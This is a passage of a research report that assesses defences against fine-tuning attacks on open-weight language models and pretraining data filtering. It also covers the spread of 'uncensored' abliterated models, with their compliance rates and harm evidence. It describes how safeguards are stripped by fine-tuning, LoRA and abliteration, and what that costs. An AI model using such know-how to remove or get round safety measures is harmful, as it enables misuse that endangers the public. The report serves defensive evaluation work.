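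Tamirisa and colleagues accepted this result and found the cause. A bug in a software library had made their test attacks reuse example orders from the attacks simulated in training, so TAR had in effect been trained against the tests. After fixing the bug, they found that TAR consistently withstood 500 steps of fine-tuning but not 1,000. Their revised paper covers 26 attackers in biosecurity, with 500 steps as the default, and reports an average accuracy of 35.2% after the attacks. That result is weaker than their original claim, but still far better than the 61 to 66% for the methods they compared it with.

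The choice of software also affected the results. The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own attack code. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on RepNoise with the same data and settings, but used a standard training library that many people had improved over the years. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as undefended Llama 2. Attacks on TAR also became more stable. Home-made attack code can thus unintentionally make a defence look stronger than it is.

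Small changes to an attack's settings could change its results even when the software stayed the same. One of the original attacks on TAR gave erratic results, but it succeeded consistently after Qi and colleagues slightly altered its training schedule. They suspect that TAR works largely by making training unstable in the first few steps, and whether that happens depends on the attacker's settings. TAR's measure of damage was meant to prevent the defence from affecting only the start of an attack. If they are right, it did not fully do so.

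Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely defeated TAR, but their main result obscured this by averaging over all 28 attackers. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. If a defence held 26 attackers to 25% accuracy and let the other two reach 65%, the average would still be below 28%, even though anyone using either of the two successful methods would recover nearly all of the suppressed capability.

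### Hidden knowledge and side effects

The format of the questions could make the first released version of TAR look safer than it was. In the standard test, it scored about 25% on biosecurity, about what random guessing would score. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the model's choice from its full reply. TAR's accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

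Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the texts meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. These contained a lot of biology, so training on them was restoring what another part of the training was meant to suppress. The team removed the biology and released a version without this weakness.

The corrected version often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Qi and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher when a second language model has more difficulty predicting the text. The average perplexity of answers to 100 harmless biology questions was 3.8 for undefended Llama 3, 5.0 for the first TAR release and 16.4 for the corrected one.

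Both versions were also much worse at tasks that have nothing to do with biology:

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The original paper measured the loss of ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to pick a letter. The defended model's scores fell much further on mathematics and programming, which require coherent writing. The last row shows that it also more often answered harmful requests in general, perhaps because training it to forget one subject weakened its earlier training to refuse.

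Qi and colleagues also doubt that either defence removes information. If a model has lost some knowledge, training on data without that knowledge can't bring it back. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biosecurity accuracy after fine-tuning on the same data its makers had used to preserve its ordinary abilities.

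This conflicts with two findings on RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues reported that it could mitigate attacks with harmless data. They also found that a simple classifier using the defended model's internal activity was worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, and that an attack did not restore the classifier's accuracy. The recovery from harmless examples is stronger evidence because it shows what the model can do, whereas a classifier may fail only because the information is in a form it can't detect. Both defences therefore seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, which is a reason to consider data filtering instead.

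Qi and colleagues object to claims that go beyond the attacks a team has tried, but they see value in the work. They credit both teams with stating clearly what they were defending against, and they think later versions could do better. They also accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases or protect a model from accidental damage.

### TamperBench's results on defences

Qi and colleagues re-tested two defences on two models. Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range with TamperBench, which searches for the most damaging version of each attack and discards versions that ruin the model. Of the five defended models that other researchers had released, only two did notably better than undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

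The TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack it got only about 18% of the exam questions right, compared with 45% for undefended Llama 3. About 8 percentage points of this loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Because the model lost more than half of its exam score, its lower harmfulness score is hard to attribute to durable safety.

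The other was CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. The CRL model kept its exam score, and after harmless fine-tuning its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both models averaged 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues then built 21 defended models of their own by applying each of seven defences, including Booster, TAR and a variant of Vaccine, to three models with 8 billion parameters. They used the settings from the original papers. None of the 21 models resisted the full set of attacks while staying useful.

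The Vaccine variant and another defence, CTRL, damaged the models most. On Llama 3, they cut exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. Average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning was still at least 0.70. Booster, CRL and two other defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

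The test may have been unfair to these defences, because several were designed to stop much weaker attacks and the settings from their papers may not have suited all three models. Hossain and colleagues checked both points for Booster and for another team's implementation of TAR. They designed a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data, and searched for the defence settings that resisted it best. Then they searched again for the best attack on the defences with those settings.

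Against the weakened attack, a tuned Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the pretrained Llama 3, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and TAR lowered the score of the post-trained Llama 3 from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually reduced the damage to the model's abilities as well. But the full-strength LoRA attack produced scores of at least 0.82 against both tuned and untuned defences.

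The result for Booster on Qwen3-8B is the most encouraging in the study. A careless company might assemble a dataset with 2% harmful examples, or a customer might slip one past a provider's checks. Someone fine-tuning downloaded weights would use a higher percentage, since nothing prevents them from making every example harmful.

These results fit a broader pattern that Casper and colleagues found in a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by outsiders found that the best defences resist several hundred. This is probably because developers look for attacks on their own defence until they run out of time or ideas, and an outsider then needs to find only one that they missed.

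### Newer defences

When one kind of attack broke an early version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the rehearsals. Average biosecurity accuracy after that kind of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses one at a time, but a developer can patch only the weaknesses it finds before release. They also found that longer rehearsals made the safeguard last longer.

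Both *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and Kuo and colleagues report that some defences also fail against changes that need no training. Kuo and colleagues think this happens because designers assume that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, not just stop it from refusing.

They propose ART, a 2026 method that adds one of these changes to the defensive training and works on top of defences such as TAR and SEAM. In their own tests, it lowered the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20%, which would be a modest gain even if it held up elsewhere. The results for SpecDef and RefusalGuard, two other defences from 2026, also come from the people who designed them. After what happened to TAR, it makes sense to treat such results as provisional until an outside team has tried to break the defence.

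### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders reasonably reply that no safeguard is unbreakable, and that one can be useful even if it only increases the resources an attack requires. Rosati and colleagues count a defense as successful if breaking it would take more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise say that TAR increases the resources an attacker needs at the start, and that people can eventually get around it.

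The value of such a safeguard depends on how much it raises the cost, and the papers count steps rather than dollars. Suppose each step uses 64 examples of 1,000 tokens. An attack of 5,000 steps then processes 320 million tokens. On the weekend machine, using the earlier estimates of speed and price, the time and cost are:

| Model size | Time for 5,000 steps | Cost at $4.50 per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|
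| 8 billion parameters | 80 minutes | $48 |
| 70 billion | 12 hours | $420 |
| 1 trillion | 7 days | $6,000 |

TAR's original claim concerned a model with 8 billion parameters. Even if it had held up completely, it would have shown resistance to an attack costing about $48. To survive a single fine-tuning run lasting the whole weekend, a safeguard on such a model would have to withstand about 180,000 steps of this size, hundreds of times more than defences have withstood in outside tests.

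The same number of steps is a bigger obstacle on a larger model because each step takes more compute. If a safeguard withstood 5,000 steps on a trillion-parameter model, getting past it would use up the weekend budget, even before counting the extra machines needed to hold the weights. But nobody has shown that TAR works at that size, and Tamirisa and colleagues say that scaling it up would be computationally difficult. An attacker can also make each step cheaper by using fewer examples, so the number of steps a safeguard withstands is a poor guide to the cost of removing it.

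A defence can require skill and patience from an attacker as well as money. Someone who tries once, with poor settings, may conclude that a TAR model can't be fine-tuned and give up. This would stop some people, though probably not many, since running the same attack five times takes no expertise. Searching over settings, as TamperBench does, takes a little more expertise, but software automates most of it.

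Only one person or group has to pay to remove a safeguard from a downloadable model, because they can then share the modified weights. A cost of $6,000 might deter a lone amateur, but it is trivial for a group, and it works out to $6 per person if a thousand people use the result. Meanwhile, the defence's side effects affect every legitimate user. The corrected TAR model answered fewer than one in twenty school mathematics problems correctly, and few developers would accept that in exchange for a small increase in an attacker's bill.

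The reply is more convincing where a provider keeps the weights, because the provider can limit how long a customer trains, inspect the data, and replace a safeguard that has failed. A tuned Booster's resistance to 64 steps of fine-tuning with 2% harmful data could then be useful. A defence that withstands only mild fine-tuning could also protect companies that adapt an open model for ordinary work and don't want to lose its refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues consider such protection real progress, as long as its makers don't present it as security against attackers.

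A developer that overestimates a safeguard may release the weights of a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and policymakers may treat the safeguard as sufficient. If somebody breaks the safeguard a week later, the developer cannot recall the model.

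## Models that never learned the dangerous material

RepNoise and TAR both start with a model already trained on the dangerous material, and fine-tuning restores much of that knowledge. Data filtering removes the material before training, so an attacker has to teach it to the model. That takes far more than the ten examples that may be enough to stop a model from refusing questions about viruses.

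### The Deep Ignorance experiment

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025; peer-reviewed version 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filters targeted biology that is related to biological threats but harmless enough for open research, as a proxy for material too dangerous to publish.

The full filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers had a larger language model go through thousands of papers on the target subjects and pick out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. This stage keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier filters the other 8%. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. Because dangerous facts can turn up outside scientific papers,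 they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles.

The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter discards every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Both discard plenty of harmless biology text because the researchers preferred that to missing something dangerous. They also released a much more lenient setting, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but left it out of the main tests.

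Using both filtering stages throughout, including building the classifier, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. It may have added a larger percentage to the financial cost, since the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

O'Brien and colleagues first measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they used two harder versions. The first drops every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column of the table is the average score on four tests of ordinary knowledge, common sense and reading.

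| Training data | Biology, options shown together | Biology, answers rated separately | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing when they rated each answer separately. When they saw the options together, they scored about ten points above guessing, either because they still knew something or because they were good at multiple-choice tests. The drops are modest partly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original public test, and it is weaker than other open models of its size.

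Filtering did little harm to ordinary performance. The average score was higher with the weak filter, but almost entirely because of one reading test, where the score rose from 47% to 54%, so the gain is probably luck. With the strong filter, the score on a broad academic exam fell 1.7 points.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with two defences added after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity stays the same on harmless text but shifts in an unrelated direction on dangerous text. The second defence combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

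The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these defences. Harmless fine-tuning had brought the knowledge back in models protected by RepNoise and TAR, but it did not do so in the filtered models. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on encyclopaedia text, their biology scores did not rise, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is the best evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge rather than having it suppressed.

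The attacks ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure may not be the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reads it that way, and estimates that an attacker with suitable data could recover the performance for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

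An attacker could also ignore the filtered model and train an equivalent one on unfiltered data. Training one of these models took about 3.14 × 10^22 operations, or 57 times the weekend budget, which would cost roughly $99,000 at $4.50 per processor-hour. That is theoretically the most a safeguard on this model could make an attacker spend, and undoing the filter costs about a thousandth of it.

O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data. The biology papers they used for fine-tuning came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and text that contains real weapons knowledge should be harder to assemble. They don't know how much worse an attack would go with a poor dataset. Unlike the other obstacles in this report, this one can't be overcome by renting more processors. But as with modified weights, one group can do the work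 and pass the dataset on. Another open model, trained on unfiltered data, could also write some of it.

The published curves average four fine-tuning runs, two of which used LoRA, so they may hide a more successful run, as TAR's averages did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

### Dangerous text from outside the model

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and meant to be hard for non-experts without those abstracts. With the right abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore does little to stop a model that can search the web from explaining what it finds.

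How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what a person could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so it may offer little extra help. That seems right for the questions in their test, where the abstract contains the answer. The argument is less reassuring for a model that can combine fifty papers into a plan and then help troubleshoot it.

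Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped it resist answering even when it was given the abstract. The combination also did better than filtering alone against two other attacks, one that puts 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt and one that interferes with the model's internal activity. Adding circuit breaking hardly changed the model's resistance to fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination.

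They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with errors, then mixed the altered versions into the last stage of training. This slowed later learning slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. Even false text about biology may have made the models better at handling the test's questions.

The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run one filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vetted biologists, access to a database of the missing material.

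### Facts and skills

Filtering works less well on bad behaviour than on specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned versions of those models, filtering did not consistently make them more durable.

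Their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that a model needs precise knowledge to describe a laboratory technique, and only a small share of documents contains it. A model needs no such knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, and training on examples of bad behaviour may even help it recognise and avoid such behaviour. The hypothesis fits the evidence so far, but the two sets of experiments differ in many ways besides the kind of text removed.

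Hacking skills would probably be hard to filter out of training data. A developer could leave out reports of particular attacks, but finding a new flaw in a browser depends mainly on reading and writing code well, and few developers would sell a model that can't program. The same material also teaches people to defend software. Filtering is probably most justified in biology and chemistry, where some dangerous knowledge is specialised and of little use to most customers.

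### Filtering by developers and in other kinds of model

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier developers already use a basic form of filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements about filtering from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and found no precise account of what the companies removed, how much they removed, or whether it worked. O'Brien says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic later released a paper on pretraining filters with results similar to his own.

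O'Brien's team also published its models and, in the model card *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, asked others to attack them and look for cases where filtering is less durable than the original experiments suggest. TamperBench left out models of this kind. The closest thing to an outside test comes from groups that filtered and attacked their own models.

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such models help biologists predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually release the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out the viral proteins lowered performance on them and hardly affected performance on other proteins. The effect was larger in bigger models, mainly because the unfiltered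 models improved faster with size.

It didn't last under fine-tuning. Training on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance at every size:

| Parameters | Operations needed to recover sequence prediction |
|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | under 0.04 × 10^18 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 × 10^18 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^18 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 × 10^18 |

The last row corresponds to $47 to $79 of processor time, less than a twentieth of the weekend budget. The cost rises steeply with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but these figures are weak evidence of how far the trend continues. The attacker can also find data more easily in this case, because viral sequences are in public databases.

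In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report an even quicker recovery in language models, with medicine as the excluded subject. They removed the most heavily medical documents, 20% of the training text, and then fine-tuned the models on medical articles. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one.

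That is about 1/3,000 of the 305 million tokens used in the Deep Ignorance attacks, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts the next token of a medical article, which a model can quickly get better at by picking up the style of medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a larger model could answer specialised questions. This difference is a good reason to say what the model had recovered when quoting a number of tokens.

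A more precise filter can remove individual words and passages instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that filtering whole documents discards too much good data, because unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, removing medical tokens roughly doubled the fine-tuning needed for recovery, from 100,000 to 230,000 tokens.

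Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that confines what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a small set of its weights. The developer can delete those weights before release, or keep them in a second version for trusted users. A company could then sell both versions after a single training run, whereas ordinary filtering would require a separate run for each.

### Making later learning harder

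If an attacker can always teach a filtered model what it missed, a developer might try to make the model learn that material more slowly. Glarou and Jaggi tried this during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

At 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. An ordinary unlearning method, applied after pretraining, achieved only 1.5 times. The model lost little general ability, although it did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even so, the weekend machine, at its assumed speed, would process 2.09 million tokens with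 a model of this size in about four seconds. Glarou and Jaggi stress that every method they tested failed under the attacks they ran.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) work on a finished model instead, which avoids the expense of pretraining a new one. They distinguish ordinary unlearning, which suppresses what a model knows, from preemptive unlearning, which tries to stop it from learning something later. In one test, unlearning methods lowered a model's score on facts it had never seen to as little as 0.032, but fine-tuning then raised that score to 0.257, so a low score before release was a poor indicator of how easily the model would learn.

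Their defence uses a detail of how networks learn. Many units in a Llama or Qwen model multiply their input h by weights w to get a number u, then pass u through a fixed curve φ. When the model trains, the correction to w, which comes from what researchers call the gradient, is proportional to

c × φ′(u) × h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the curve at u and c stands for the influence of the rest of the network. For the curve these models use, the slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. A unit whose u is far below zero therefore hardly learns at all. Gradient sealing pushes selected units into that region in three steps:

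1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material.
2. Find the units whose u rose most in the copy, then discard the copy.
3. Train the original model to keep u low in those units when it processes forbidden text.

The last step minimises

L = L_suppress + λ_s × average of max(0, u − τ)² + λ_r × L_retain

The middle term penalises a selected unit whenever u is above τ, a threshold well below zero. L_suppress discourages forbidden answers, L_retain preserves ordinary ability, and the two λs set the relative weights of the terms.

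Li and colleagues tested this on models that had never seen facts about 20 authors. The defender had some facts about each author, and the attacker fine-tuned on different facts about the same authors. The table shows how much of the attacker's material the models could reproduce after five passes of fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives each model's score under the best of eight other defences.

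| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.33 | 12.40 | 12.93 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.41 | 19.89 | 19.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.63 | 18.03 | 18.83 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 6.69 | 4.44 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 26.36 | 21.81 | 22.80 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 90.92 | 92.85 | 92.90 |

Gradient sealing usually beat the other defences, but by small margins, and two of the six models learned slightly more with it than with no defence. The largest model learned almost everything. The 8-billion-parameter Llama looks worse on another measure. While keeping 90% of the model's ordinary ability, the attacker reached a score as high as 86.17 with gradient sealing, compared with 53.68 with no defence.

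The method did much better on the largest model when the defender had exactly the same facts as the attacker, lowering the score from 90.92 to 45.08, but a real defender can't count on having those facts. The sealing is also partial. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the average slope in the selected units by about 24% on the defender's data and 23% on the attacker's.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew it. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on related papers, the defended model answered 34.13% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.36% for the undefended one. But an older unlearning method did almost as well, at 34.83%, so the attack was probably too mild to distinguish a durable defence from an ordinary one. Researchers have tested filtering against attacks 80 times as long. All of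 these results come from the defence's designers, who tested it only against fine-tuning. An attacker who understands the defence might find a way to reopen the sealed units, as Rosati and colleagues found a way to undo SpecDef.

### Whether a model can infer what is missing

A sufficiently capable model might work out dangerous facts from the harmless science left in its training data. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any attempt to remove a capability, and the protein models provide some evidence for it. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a measure of how well the models predicted the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models and by 0.071 in models that had seen no proteins labelled as viral. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much, apparently by applying what they had learned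 from other proteins. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 13 to 60%, and the filtered training data still contained some close relatives of viral proteins.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, probably acquired knowledge of how harmful viruses are, even though its developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. A simple classifier using Evo 2's internal activity was 77% better at predicting the harmfulness of a virus's variants than one using the activity of a general language model. But the classifier was itself trained on 37 labelled examples, and a DNA model should beat a general language model at this task anyway. A comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2 would show what the filter had failed to remove.

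A model that seems to have inferred filtered knowledge may instead have learned it from passages the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. Some of that knowledge may have been in the data all along, since unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents. A better filter would catch more of these passages, but it would not stop a model from inferring what they contained.

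The evidence on scale mostly favours filtering so far. In the protein models, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models widened as they grew, when it should have shrunk if larger models were good at filling the gaps left by filtering. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in language models, up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and up to 5 billion in work by Roland and colleagues.

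Those models are tiny by current standards, though, and most of the tests measure what a model can predict or recall immediately. A frontier model can reason at length, run calculations and check its conclusions, so the trend may not hold for it. A model that knows chemistry well might derive a reaction from general principles, but it can't deduce which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory experiment. Filtering should therefore work better for experimental results, although a user who has the paper can still paste it into the prompt.

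## Modified models in circulation

People can download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed instead of spending a weekend doing it themselves. Thousands of these modified models are available, most of them on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share AI models. Press reports often don't distinguish between how many there are, how often people download them, what they will answer and what harm they have done. The evidence is decent on how many exist and what they will answer, but poor on downloads and harm.

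### Counting modified models

Many of these models were made by abliteration, which means editing a model's weights directly to cancel the internal pattern that leads to refusal. The method requires no training examples. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News. By May 2026, the site had more abliterated models than models with guardrails removed by other methods.

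Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found a much larger number. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, in late September 2026 the group found more than 29,000 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The number of modified models has been growing, but most of the difference from NPR's figure is probably due to the group's broader definition, which included models altered by any method.

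Two other counts show how much the total depends on the definition used. The peer-reviewed study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for 18 keywords, including some, such as "roleplay", that don't necessarily indicate a removed guardrail. Stokel-Walker's article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), used a few specific tags and gave a lower figure for a date nine months later.

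| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | Abliterated models |
| October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories of text models that matched any of 18 keywords |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
| July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models with tags that indicate removed guardrails |
| September 2026 | over 29,000 | Repositories advertising uncensored models |

Only the two counts of abliterated models are comparable, and they imply a tenfold increase in about two years. All five counts depend on labels that uploaders chose. People tend to post the same altered model several times, in different file formats and sizes, so the number of distinct models is probably much lower than the number of repositories.

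### Downloads

The developer of one widely used abliteration tool told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, from The Irish Times' republication of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The models average about 3,700 downloads each, while OpenAI's unmodified gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million a month.

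*Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains that Hugging Face publishes downloads by repository, not by user, so the 13 million downloads don't show how many people downloaded the models. Someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each day, for example, may download it each time. Some repositories also hide their download numbers. The study found that the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 uploaders for nearly 86%.

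Downloads can also understate use, because one person can download a model and let thousands of others use it online. This was rare in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. But in September 2026 the trade publication SC Media reported that a start-up was selling access to modified open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser. The start-up marketed the service to computer security testers but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

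### Minutes instead of a weekend

The Financial Times also ran its own test, in which it removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware.

Abliterated versions of new models, which have had their refusals removed, now appear online less than three days after release on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024, according to Tech Against Terrorism's figures in Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*. A version of one Alibaba model appeared within a day. Most people who want a model without refusals therefore have no reason to fine-tune one themselves. A weekend greatly overstates the effort of removing refusals from a popular model, but it is still a sensible yardstick for teaching a model a skill or restoring knowledge that its developer filtered out.

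Very large models are a partial exception. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes that abliteration is uncertain at that scale and often makes the model worse. But in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) he also cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision its weights would take 5,600 gigabytes, almost nine times the memory of the weekend machine. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because it disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers a modified version as an online service.

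### What modified models will answer

Uploaders choose labels such as "uncensored" themselves, and tests suggest that these labels are usually accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 representative modified models on unsafe requests about topics such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion, which fits the finding from the removal experiments that refusals are no harder to remove from larger models.

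Tech Against Terrorism has run two tests. In July 2026 it published a pilot that put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, two of which were modified versions that anyone could download. The modified models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, according to the group's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026).

The second test, published in October, used 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on how consistently it refused, with more weight on more serious subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 97, and an abliterated version of it scored about 3. Both versions come from the same original, so the difference is due to the modification rather than to differences between developers.

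The pass mark is less informative. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 modified models failed, but so did about three in five of all ranked models. Unmodified models also gave more help when the user offered an innocent-sounding reason for asking.

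These figures don't measure whether the answers would work. According to CBS News, the group acknowledges that it scored models on whether they supplied the requested information and did not check whether anyone could use it. The July pilot partly addressed this by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches. According to Hadley, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Only two of the 27 were modified, so at least 13 of the 15 still had whatever guardrails their developers had given them.

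Tech Against Terrorism is also campaigning for governments and developers to fund tests like these. Its scores are still worth considering because they agree with the academic results, but its judgements of how much an answer would help an attacker are harder for outsiders to check.

### Evidence of harm

There is little evidence that anyone has caused harm by acting on a modified model's answers to dangerous questions. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used modified models, aside from one extremist chatbot. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described National Socialist gave a modified model a persona and charged $14.88 for access. LBC's headline, about extremists who strip chatbots of their controls to help plan terror attacks, goes well beyond what Tech Against Terrorism found.

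Some coverage also mentions more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths, from Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of incidents in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools of any kind, so they are not a count of attacks using modified models. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with the guardrails in place.

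Anecdotes suggest that extremists and criminals are at least interested in uncensored models. The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. NPR mentions a cybercrime forum where someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. The evidence for ordinary crime is somewhat better. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, cites research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on them.

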